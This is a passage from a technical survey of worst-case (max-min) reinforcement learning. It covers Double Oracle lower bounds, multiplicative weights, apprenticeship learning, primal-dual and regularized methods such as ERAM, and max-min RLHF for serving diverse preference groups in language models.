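*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that Double Oracle can also be extremely slow. In one of the paper's games, two players each build a k-digit binary number, one digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should choose the largest possible number. But if the largest number on the opponent's list is m, the best response is never more than m + 1, so the algorithm climbs one number at a time. With 20 digits and random starting numbers, Double Oracle takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average, although the game has only a few dozen states.

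This example is a partially observable stochastic game, and it does not depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. Double Oracle also takes exponentially many rounds to find an exact equilibrium in a simpler zero-sum game where both players see the state, however it breaks ties, but it needs only on the order of 1/ε rounds to get within ε of one. In other games of this kind, even a good approximation can take exponentially many rounds, but the proofs assume that the algorithm breaks some or all ties in the least helpful way. If such a game is also a tree, the proofs also assume the worst starting policies.

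The tree-shaped example is also an MDP with an uncertain reward function. The agent starts in one of k states at random, takes one of two actions, and then the run ends. The adversary chooses between two lists of rewards in each state, so there are 2ᵏ candidate reward functions. This set is s-rectangular, so a planner could solve each state separately. But with the worst tie-breaking and starting policies, Double Oracle needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds to get closer than 2/k to an equilibrium. This bound no longer holds if the algorithm ignores best responses that don't improve on the current mixture by some minimum amount.

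Both players have exponentially many strategies in all these games, so the results don't show how slow the algorithm can be with a short list of candidates. Zhang and Sandholm say that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are enough even for very large games.

### Multiplicative weights

A simpler method, which repeatedly finds the worst candidate for the current policy and plans for that candidate, never converges in the running example. Candidate 1 is worst for "always a", and the best response to it is "always b". Candidate 2 is worst for "always b", and the best response to it is "always a" again. Averaging the two policies equally would guarantee only 1.25, less than always taking a. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns of such loops and recommends multiplicative weights, which is almost as simple and has strong guarantees.

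An older remedy is fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other side's past choices. The averages converge to an equilibrium, but proving a good general rate of convergence is hard. In 2024 Zhang and Sandholm called this one of the oldest open problems in game theory.

The multiplicative-weights method adjusts the weights gradually. First scale the rewards so that every return is between 0 and 1, and give the K candidates equal weights. Then repeat the following for T rounds:

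1. Call the oracle to find the best policy for the weighted average of the candidates.
2. Compute that policy's return under each candidate.
3. Multiply each candidate's weight by exp(−η × return), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The algorithm increases the relative weight of candidate reward functions under which the policy does badly, so they have more influence on later policies. At the end, the agent draws one of the T policies at random and follows it for the whole run.

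To see how good this is, let Vₜₖ be the return of round t's policy under candidate k, and let mₜ = Σₖ wₜₖ Vₜₖ be its return under that round's weights. Without the rescaling, the K weights start at 1 each and add up to K. Round t multiplies this total by

Σₖ wₜₖ exp(−ηVₜₖ) ≤ exp(−ηmₜ + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1. After T rounds the total is therefore at most K exp(−η Σₜ mₜ + Tη²/8). It is also at least as large as candidate k's own weight, exp(−η Σₜ Vₜₖ). Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

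(1/T) Σₜ Vₜₖ ≥ (1/T) Σₜ mₜ − (ln K)/(ηT) − η/8.

The left side is the expected return of a randomly drawn policy under candidate k. Each mₜ is the best possible return under some mixture of the candidates, so it is at least the maximin value. The last two terms are the error. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals

√(ln K / 2T).

This holds for every candidate, so the final mixture's worst-case return is within √(ln K / 2T) of the maximin value.

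For K = 100 and an error of 0.05, the method needs about 920 rounds, from ln 100 / (2 × 0.05²), with η = 0.2. Squaring the number of candidates to 10,000 only doubles the number of rounds, but halving the error quadruples it.

The error is on the scale from 0 to 1, so reaching a given error in units of return takes more rounds when the discount factor is high. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100. An error of 0.05 is then 5 units of return, and reducing it to 1 unit would take about 23,000 rounds. The lowest mₜ so far is an upper bound on the maximin value and the mixture's worst-case return is a lower bound, so the planner can stop earlier if the two are close enough.

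In the running example, if we halve the returns to fit the scale, each round of "always a" raises the logarithm of w₁/w₂ by η/4, and each round of "always b" lowers it by 3η/4. The weights eventually fluctuate around (3/4, 1/4), and the oracle chooses "always a" in about three rounds out of four. The policy keeps switching from round to round, but the average of the policies approaches the maximin mixture.

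### The method's origins in apprenticeship learning

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses multiplicative weights, which Freund and Schapire had earlier applied to games, to learn from an expert's behaviour. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng tried to match the expert's average amount of each feature, such as speed, so the apprentice performed about as well as the expert even when the expert performed badly. Syed and Schapire instead assume that the reward is a weighted average of k features, each scored so that more is better, and maximize the apprentice's advantage over the expert under the worst-case weights. Their bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows with k ln k.

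If no expert is available, setting the expert's feature totals to zero leaves the maximin problem with one candidate reward function per feature. The guarantee also covers approximately optimal planners, with an extra error that depends on how far each policy falls short of optimal.

They tested the method in a simple simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The earlier algorithm copied this exactly, while the new one drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, hit other cars on purpose and left the road. The earlier algorithm copied this expert too, while the new one drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road, and did the same when it had no expert to learn from.

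Syed and Schapire call this last policy the best for the worst-case reward. But driving slowly and safely would do equally well in the worst case, because the speed feature is 1/2 at the lowest speed and the other two features are never above 1/2. The algorithm probably returned the faster policy because multiplicative weights never reach zero, so every best response is computed with some weight on speed.

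The apprentice can only improve on the expert in this way if the designers know which features are good. Syed and Schapire suggest that designers who are unsure about a feature include both it and its negative. If they do this for every feature, the best worst-case advantage is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

### Averaging the policies correctly

All these methods produce a mixture of policies, but sometimes the agent needs a single stationary policy. McMahan averages the occupancy measures, using the mixture's probabilities as weights, and the division rule then gives the policy. If policy i has probability pᵢ and makes μᵢ(s) discounted visits to state s, the result is

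π(a | s) = Σᵢ pᵢ μᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ pᵢ μᵢ(s).

Each policy's weight in a state is therefore proportional to how often it visits that state. Averaging the action probabilities without the factor μᵢ(s) can invalidate the guarantee.

For example, suppose an agent in a single state can continue or stop, and γ = 0.9. Candidate 1 gives a reward of 1 each time the agent continues, and candidate 2 gives 10 when it stops. Always continuing returns (10, 0) and stopping at once returns (0, 10), so choosing between these policies with a fair coin guarantees an expected return of 5. Always continuing makes 10 discounted visits to the state, and stopping at once makes 1. The correct average weights the two policies by these visits, so it continues with probability 10/11 at every step and also returns (5, 5). Averaging the action probabilities with equal weights gives a policy that continues with probability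 1/2. It returns about (0.91, 9.09), so the guarantee drops from 5 to 0.91.

With multiplicative weights, every round counts equally, so the planner can keep a running total of the occupancy measures and discard the policies. The oracle algorithms set the policies' probabilities only at the end, so the planner has to store each policy or be able to recompute it.

A single policy picked from the mixture may do worse than the mixture under the true reward function. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of the policies must do as well as the mixture, but which one depends on the true reward function. In the running example, it is "always b" under candidate 1 and "always a" under candidate 2. Choosing the policy from the last round does not avoid this problem.

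### A set of policies for the worst-case reward

An agent that learns its reward function just before acting can keep the whole list of policies and choose from it. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) builds such a list for rewards of the form w · φ, where φ is a vector of d known features and w can be any vector of length at most 1. Once told w, the agent uses the policy on the list with the highest return for that w.

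The algorithm starts with the best policy for a random w. It then finds the w for which the best policy on the list does worst, trains a new policy for that w, and adds it to the list. It stops when the new policy does no better for that w than the best policy already on the list. These are the steps of the Single Oracle algorithm, with a ball of reward functions in place of weights on K candidates.

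Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly improves the worst case. If the planner is exact, the Single Oracle argument shows that no larger set of policies could have a better worst case once the algorithm stops. Dropping policies that don't tie for best under the current worst reward saves memory without lowering the guarantee.

The shape of the reward set also matters. The features are never negative, so if each weight could vary independently between −1 and 1, the worst reward would always assign −1 to every feature, and the algorithm would need only one kind of policy. With a ball, the adversary must choose which features to penalize most, and its choice changes as the list grows.

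As with other convex sets, the best fixed mixture of the listed policies has the same worst-case return as choosing from the list after seeing the reward function w. For instance, if exactly one feature is present at each step, the worst-case average reward per step is at most −1/√d. The agent can reach this limit with a single policy if it can spend equal time on every feature.

Choosing from a list of policies also helps when the reward isn't the worst possible one. Zahavy and colleagues tested their sets on 500 random reward functions in a 10 × 10 grid world with four kinds of items. A policy chosen without seeing the reward would average about zero, since w and −w are equally likely. The algorithm reached an average of 0.07 with two policies. Two simpler methods, one that trained each policy for a single feature and one that trained each for a random reward, needed four. To reach 0.1,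 the algorithm needed four policies and the others needed seven and nine. These averages are encouraging because the algorithm optimizes the worst case.

An agent can do better still by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of the policies. This rule, called generalized policy improvement, is never worse than choosing one policy for the whole run, and it did better in the grid world.

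The last experiments used six simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a two-legged walker, with rewards that were linear in up to 24 measurements of position and velocity. Reinforcement learning replaced an exact planner, with two million training steps per policy. The worst case improved as the list grew, and the cheetah, hopper and walker learned several distinct ways of moving and holding their bodies without being given rewards for doing so.

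## Learning worst-case policies from samples with function approximation

Often the agent has only a simulator or a log of past runs, not the transition probabilities that a linear program needs. There may also be too many states to list, so a neural network has to represent the policy. The learner then has to estimate returns from runs, and its best-response oracle becomes a reinforcement learning algorithm that usually doesn't find the best policy. With an approximate oracle, the planner also loses its stopping rule, because the oracle's return is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the maximin value only if no policy can beat it.

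The worst-case return is also not concave in the network's parameters, although it is concave in the occupancy measure, so a search that improves the parameters step by step can get stuck below the maximum. If the network cannot represent every policy, the order of moves can matter again. In the running example, a network limited to deterministic policies can guarantee at most 1.5, but if the adversary must announce its weights first, the network can always achieve at least 1.625.

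In what follows, the learner can score each training run under every candidate reward function, but it cannot tell from the scores which candidate is correct. The finished policy does not use the scores.

### Unknown transitions in small problems

Unknown transition probabilities are manageable if the states can still be listed. In *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023) study a controller whose decisions give several people different rewards. After each run, the controller updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, and a margin of error for each. It adds each reward's margin to its estimate, then solves a program whose variables are z(s, a, s′), the frequency of taking action a in state s and moving to s′. Linear constraints keep the implied transition probabilities within their margins,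 so the max-min version is still a linear program.

These optimistic estimates lead the controller to explore parts of the problem it knows little about, where it either gets high rewards or learns that its estimates were too high. Over T runs of H steps, the total shortfall from the maximin value grows as H²|S|√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, so the average shortfall per run goes to zero as T grows.

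A controller that has only a fixed log of old runs cannot collect new data, so Ju and colleagues subtract the margins instead of adding them. The resulting policy avoids poorly known actions. Its shortfall depends on how well the log covers the states and actions that the best policy would use.

### Following the reward function that looks worst

For larger problems, Ju and colleagues use a policy gradient. At each update, the learner does the following:

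1. Collect n runs with the current policy.
2. Average the total reward of these runs under each candidate, and pick the candidate k with the lowest average.
3. Change the policy's parameters θ in the direction (1/n) Σ Rₖ(run) Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ), where the first sum is over the runs and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

The last step makes actions more likely if they occurred in runs with a high reward under candidate k. It is an ordinary policy-gradient step for one reward function, so the method is easy to add to existing software.

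In the running example, let p again be the probability of taking a. Raising p changes the return at a rate of −1/2 under candidate 1 and 3/2 under candidate 2. With exact returns, the method raises p when it is below 3/4 and lowers it when it is above. With a fixed step size, p never settles, and it takes about three small steps down for each large step up. A smaller step size keeps p closer to 3/4.

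When returns are estimated, the method can settle on the wrong policy. For a fixed policy, the lowest of several noisy averages is, on average, below the lowest true return, because it tends to be one that is low by chance. At p = 3/4, both true returns are 1.625, but the lower of the two 20-run averages has a mean of about 1.34.

The choice of candidate is also unreliable. At p = 3/4 each candidate looks worst about half the time, but the steps cancel out only if the learner takes three times as many for candidate 1 as for candidate 2. The policy therefore drifts towards a until candidate 1 looks worst often enough. The table shows where the policy ends up with small steps if the learner uses the same runs to pick the candidate and to compute the gradient.

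| Runs per update | p settles near | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| Exact returns | 0.75 | 1.625 |

The learner in the first row fails in a different way. It uses one run per update, so it takes the minimum within each run and maximizes the expected minimum. The best policy for that objective always takes b.

Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, but they explain in a footnote that they mean it approaches the true gradient as the number of runs grows. Statisticians call this consistency, and a consistent estimate can still have the errors shown in the table when the number of runs is finite. The paper does not establish how fast the method converges.

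They tested both methods on randomly generated problems with two states, two actions, two reward functions and three steps. The optimistic program was close to optimal after about 550 runs. The policy gradient, with a small neural network and 20 runs per update, came close within 1,000 updates, or 20,000 runs. These problems are too small to show much about how well the policy gradient would work with a large network.

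### Why simple primal-dual learning goes in circles

A primal-dual method also keeps weights on the candidate reward functions and changes them gradually, so the policy learns from a mixture. The learner takes one gradient step on the policy to raise its weighted return and another on the weights to lower that return.

In the running example, let w be the weight on candidate 1. The weighted return is

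w(2 − p/2) + (1 − w)(1/2 + 3p/2).

With step size η, the updates are

p ← p + η(3/2 − 2w) and w ← w − η(3/2 − 2p).

If p and w are both exactly 3/4, neither changes. From any other point, each keeps changing in response to the other. When p is above 3/4, candidate 1 has the lower return, so w rises. Once w passes 3/4, the agent starts to favour b and p falls. When p gets back to 3/4, w is still above 3/4, so p keeps falling.

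Each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by exactly 1 + 4η², so the pair spirals outwards until it reaches the limits of 0 and 1. At η = 0.025, the distance doubles about every 555 updates, and a smaller η slows this growth but does not reverse it.

The average of p over each lap is still close to 3/4. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason. A player's regret is how much more it could have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies measures how far those averages are from equilibrium, and it equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds. Under many learning rules, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the averages converge to equilibrium even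 if the strategies themselves cycle or behave chaotically.

That is good enough for a planner that can average occupancy measures. Averages are much less convenient for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies. The learner has to either store many networks and draw one at random before each run, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Recent work therefore tries to make the final policy converge.

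### Alternating between weights and values

Park and colleagues avoid the chase by solving the dual problem, a search over the weights. With their entropy bonus added to the mixed rewards, an agent in a state where action a has value Q(a) maximizes

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a).

At the maximum, Q(a) − α ln π(a) is the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Substituting this back gives a maximum of α ln Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α). The value of a state under weights w therefore satisfies

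v(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( [ Σₖ wₖ rₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] / α ).

This is Bellman's equation with a smooth maximum. The entropy bonus is concave in the occupancy measure, so the order of moves is still irrelevant, and the max-min problem becomes

minimize L(w) = Σₛ p₀(s) v(s) over the weights.

Park and colleagues prove that L is still convex and that the bonus smooths out its corners, which gives it a continuous gradient.

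To estimate the gradient of L, the learner adds small random changes to the current weights, making 20 nearby weight vectors, and copies its value network once for each. Each copy takes one learning step with its own weights, using the same stored data. The learner then fits a plane to the 20 resulting estimates of L, uses the plane's slope as the gradient, moves the weights in the direction that lowers L and discards the copies. With exact values, the slope approaches the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of L as the number of copies grows. But a copy has hardly adapted to its new weights after one step, so the theory covers an idealized version of the method.

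The learner can estimate this gradient more directly by running the current best policy and measuring its return under each candidate. L(w) is a maximum over policies, so small changes in the best policy have no first-order effect on it, and the derivative of L with respect to wₖ is that policy's return under candidate k. In the running example, where w₂ = 1 − w₁, the slope is the difference between the two returns, 3/2 − 2p, so the minimum is where the policy takes a with probability 3/4.

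The experiments compared the method with two baselines that also learn value networks. One maximizes the average of the rewards, and the other is meant to maximize the expected minimum.

| Task | Max-min method | Expected minimum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, items of each type collected | 0.96 and 2.88 | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0.76 and 2.56 |
| Species conservation, two returns | 27 and 38 | 22 and 29 | 4 and 87 |
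| Traffic signals, lowest of four returns | −1,455 | −1,837 | −2,397 |

In Four-Room, the agent has limited time to collect one item of the first type and three of the second from a maze. One policy is best for both objectives, so the task mostly shows which method learns best. The expected-minimum baseline learns slowly because its learning target stays at zero until the agent happens to collect both types.

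The species task does involve a conflict. The agent manages endangered sea otters and their prey, and a policy that maximizes the average reward almost ignores one of the two species.

The traffic agent sets the lights at a simulated intersection every 30 seconds, with four times as many cars arriving from the north and south as from the east and west. Each road's reward is proportional to the negative of its cars' total waiting time. The method learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. All four weights are positive, so in an exact solution the four returns would be nearly equal. The returns the method achieved had a standard deviation of 175 across the four roads, compared with 937 for the average-reward baseline. When Park and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.25 each instead of learning them, the gap between the busy and quiet roads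 widened again.

### Making the final policy converge

Adding a small pull towards a fixed point can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. In the running example, suppose each update also moves p and w towards 1/2 by ητ times their distance from it. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.025, the distance from the new resting point halves about every 555 steps, where before it doubled. The new resting point, p ≈ 0.762, guarantees 1.619 instead of 1.625. With τ = 1, the distance halves every 29 steps, but p ends at 0.8 and the guarantee drops to 1.6.

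The same trade-off appears in general games. *The Harder Path* (2026) regularizes a zero-sum game with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference strategy. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, at which the players' gains from deviating in the original game are at most proportional to τ.

According to Cai and colleagues, the learner can get within ε of equilibrium by setting τ in proportion to ε and making on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε updates. It has to choose τ in advance, and the guarantee applies only at the end of training. Lowering τ gradually removes both limitations, but the known error bound then falls only as T^(−1/4) after T updates, ignoring logarithms. Their own method turns any suitable learning rule whose average strategies converge into one whose current strategies converge. With full information about payoffs, its error is proportional to ln(d)/T, where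 d is the larger of the two players' action counts.

A designer who will deploy only the final policy does not need a guarantee for every round. Cai and colleagues note that the designer could run any averaging method and output the average at the last step. This is less useful with neural networks because it brings back the problem of averaging them. Cai and colleagues' method also requires payoffs to be linear in each player's strategy, and payoffs are linear in occupancy measures but not in network parameters.

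Learning only from sampled payoffs is slower. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies two players who learn from a single long run without seeing each other's actions. After t steps, the error of their current policies falls as t^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best rate for this setting was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Halving the error now takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times before. The proof assumes that the players can reach every state within a bounded expected time, whatever policies they follow.

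In Zhang's game, the opponent acts separately in each state, as with a rectangular set of reward functions, so the result does not solve the problem where rewards are coupled across states.

### A regularized game for several rewards

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, analyse a game that does fit the coupled problem. Some of them had worked on the smoothed-gradient method. The new algorithm, ERAM, needs only one network for the policy's learning algorithm and updates the weights with a formula:

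new wₖ ∝ wₖ^β exp(−(1 − β)Vₖ/τ_w),

where Vₖ is the policy's current return under candidate k, β is between 0 and 1, and τ_w sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards equality. This is close to the multiplicative-weights rule, except that the exponent β makes the learner gradually forget old returns. The policy meanwhile takes ordinary reinforcement learning steps on the weighted reward, with an entropy bonus of strength τ.

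The bias is easy to see in the running example if we ignore the policy's own bonus. The updates come to rest at

p = 3/4 + (τ_w ln 3)/2.

At τ_w = 0.1, p is 0.80 and the guarantee is 1.60. Above τ_w ≈ 0.46, the policy always takes a, which is optimal for equal weights. Noisy estimates of the worst candidate pushed p in the same direction because they also made the effective weights more equal.

A bound for larger problems follows from the size of the two bonuses. The policy's entropy adds at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) to its score, and the adversary's entropy changes it by at most τ_w ln K. The final policy's worst-case return is therefore within

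τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) + τ_w ln K

of the maximin value.

Byeon and colleagues prove that, if the states can be listed and the learner evaluates policies exactly, the policy and the weights converge to the equilibrium of the regularized game, and the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. The weights have to change more slowly than the policy. If the evaluations contain errors, so does the final policy, and the bound on its error grows as the step size shrinks.

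The theorem also requires τ_w to be at least

12K(r_max + τ ln|A|)² / (τ(1 − γ)⁴),

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. For two candidates, two actions, r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this is about 2.7 million. No other choice of τ brings it below about 665,000. Returns in this problem differ by at most 20, so the adversary would give both candidates practically equal weight, and the agent would in effect maximize their average. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't cover values of τ_w small enough to give a nearly maximin policy.

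The experiments suggest that the condition is much stricter than necessary. In random problems with two to four states, the amount a player could gain by deviating in the original, unregularized game fell quickly during training. On some of these problems, the smoothed-gradient method kept oscillating, while ERAM approached the optimal value.

Byeon and colleagues also tested a variant called ARAM, which pulls the weights towards objectives whose rewards are correlated with those of the worst objective, instead of towards equal weights. They have no convergence proof for it. The table gives the lowest return in three versions of the traffic task, averaged over five training runs.

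| Method | Four roads, even traffic | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Smoothed weight gradients | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| Follow the worst objective | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Expected minimum | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

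The fairest comparison is between ERAM and the method that follows the worst objective, because both use PPO to improve the policy. ERAM reduced the worst objective's waiting cost by about a fifth in every version. The smoothed-gradient method did worse than the expected-minimum baseline in both versions with uneven traffic. Of these two, only the smoothed-gradient method optimizes the right objective, so how well a method learns can matter more than whether its objective is exactly right.

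ERAM also needed less computation than the smoothed-gradient method. On the four-road task with even traffic, training took 111 minutes instead of 346, and each weight update used 13,704 network parameters instead of 274,084.

### Learning from several experts

These methods all need a list of K reward functions. Huang and colleagues instead search the infinite set of reward functions that fit their experts' behaviour. To test a reward function, their algorithm finds the best policy for it and checks whether any expert falls short of that policy by more than the stated limit. This takes one call to a planner for each expert.

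They prove that the ellipsoid method can find an exact solution in polynomial time. This general technique needs only such a check, but it is slow in practice. Multiplicative weights would need a separate weight for each corner of the set, and there can be exponentially many corners. They instead use follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the agent plans for the sum of all the adversary's past reward functions plus random noise. The adversary picks the reward function that is worst for the sum of the agent's past feature totals, also with noise. At the end, the agent draws one of its policies at random.

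The error after T rounds is at most k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, where k is the number of features. For five features and a probability of 90%, this bound falls to 1 after about 104,000 rounds. The experiments depended on the method doing better than its bound.

In the first experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The expert's behaviour gave no information about the fifth type's reward, so that reward could be as low as the limits allowed. The maximin agent avoided the fifth type entirely and otherwise preferred the same terrain as the expert. A baseline that gave the fifth type a random reward sometimes crossed it. When moves had random outcomes, the maximin agent kept further away from unknown terrain.

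The second experiment used cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. A blue block lay to the left of centre and a yellow one to the right, and the agent did not know the reward for passing either. Expert A, who had only the blue block present, stayed to the right. Expert B, who had only the yellow block present, also moved to the right, passing over it. An agent trained with expert A's behaviour stayed in a narrow range between the blocks. An agent trained with both experts' behaviour ranged further right, over the yellow block.

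This illustrates how evidence from different environments can combine, but it barely tests disagreement between experts, because the two experts behaved compatibly and each supplied information about a different block. The agent became less cautious because expert B's constraints ruled out reward functions that made the yellow block very bad. The experiments did not include experts with conflicting goals, which would be a harder case. The cart-pole agent also used an approximate learning algorithm that lacks the accuracy guarantee the theory requires.

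### Language models

Developers commonly train language models using a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. When groups of people prefer different responses, a single reward model tends to favour the majority. Max-min training gives each group its own reward function and maximizes the lowest score among the groups.

If we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, this is an MDP with a single step. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Park and colleagues derive the weight problem for this kind of penalty too, and their entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy chooses uniformly. With one-step runs, the best model for weights w gives response y to prompt x with probability proportional to

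π_ref(y | x) exp( Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x, y)/α ).

The max-min problem is then again a search for K weights, however large the model is.

The minimum over groups can apply to the scores of each response or to the groups' average scores over all responses. The per-response version is easier to train because the lowest group score for each response is an ordinary reward function. With averages, a group's high scores on some prompts can make up for low scores on others, which its members may not consider fair.

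MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method for groups with different preferences, uses the minimum of the groups' expected rewards as its objective. Its results depend on how well it can estimate each group's reward function, which is difficult for a small group that has supplied few comparisons. Errors in these estimates can also change which group looks worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns traits that the groups have in common, so data from large groups improve the estimates for small ones. It outperformed the best existing methods in almost all of the paper's language experiments, and the paper also proves an advantage over MaxMin-RLHF.

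*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers a continuous range of preferences w and takes the minimum over w of J_w(π), the model's overall score under each preference, so the minimum is outside the expectation. The paper proves that training on the average preference can sacrifice performance on a rare one. If one model scores Δ higher than another on common preferences and Δ lower on a rare region with probability ε, its average score is (1 − 2ε)Δ higher. With ε = 0.1, its average is 0.8Δ higher, but its worst-case score is Δ lower.

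The adversary in that paper picks a distribution over preferences rather than a single preference. The distribution comes from the Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions over weights, and a limit on its parameters keeps it from concentrating too sharply. The objective approaches the true minimum as the limit rises, so the limit plays much the same role as τ_w in ERAM.

Another approach sets a minimum standard for some objectives and maximizes the rest, instead of optimizing the worst case over reward functions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does this for language models. Its constraint multipliers act like the adversary's weights and can cause the same circling. It uses optimistic updates, in which each side responds to a forecast of the other's next move. In the version Cai and colleagues describe,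 each player counts the latest payoffs twice. Optimistic updates can make the current strategies converge without the bias of a fixed pull, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow for optimistic multiplicative weights.
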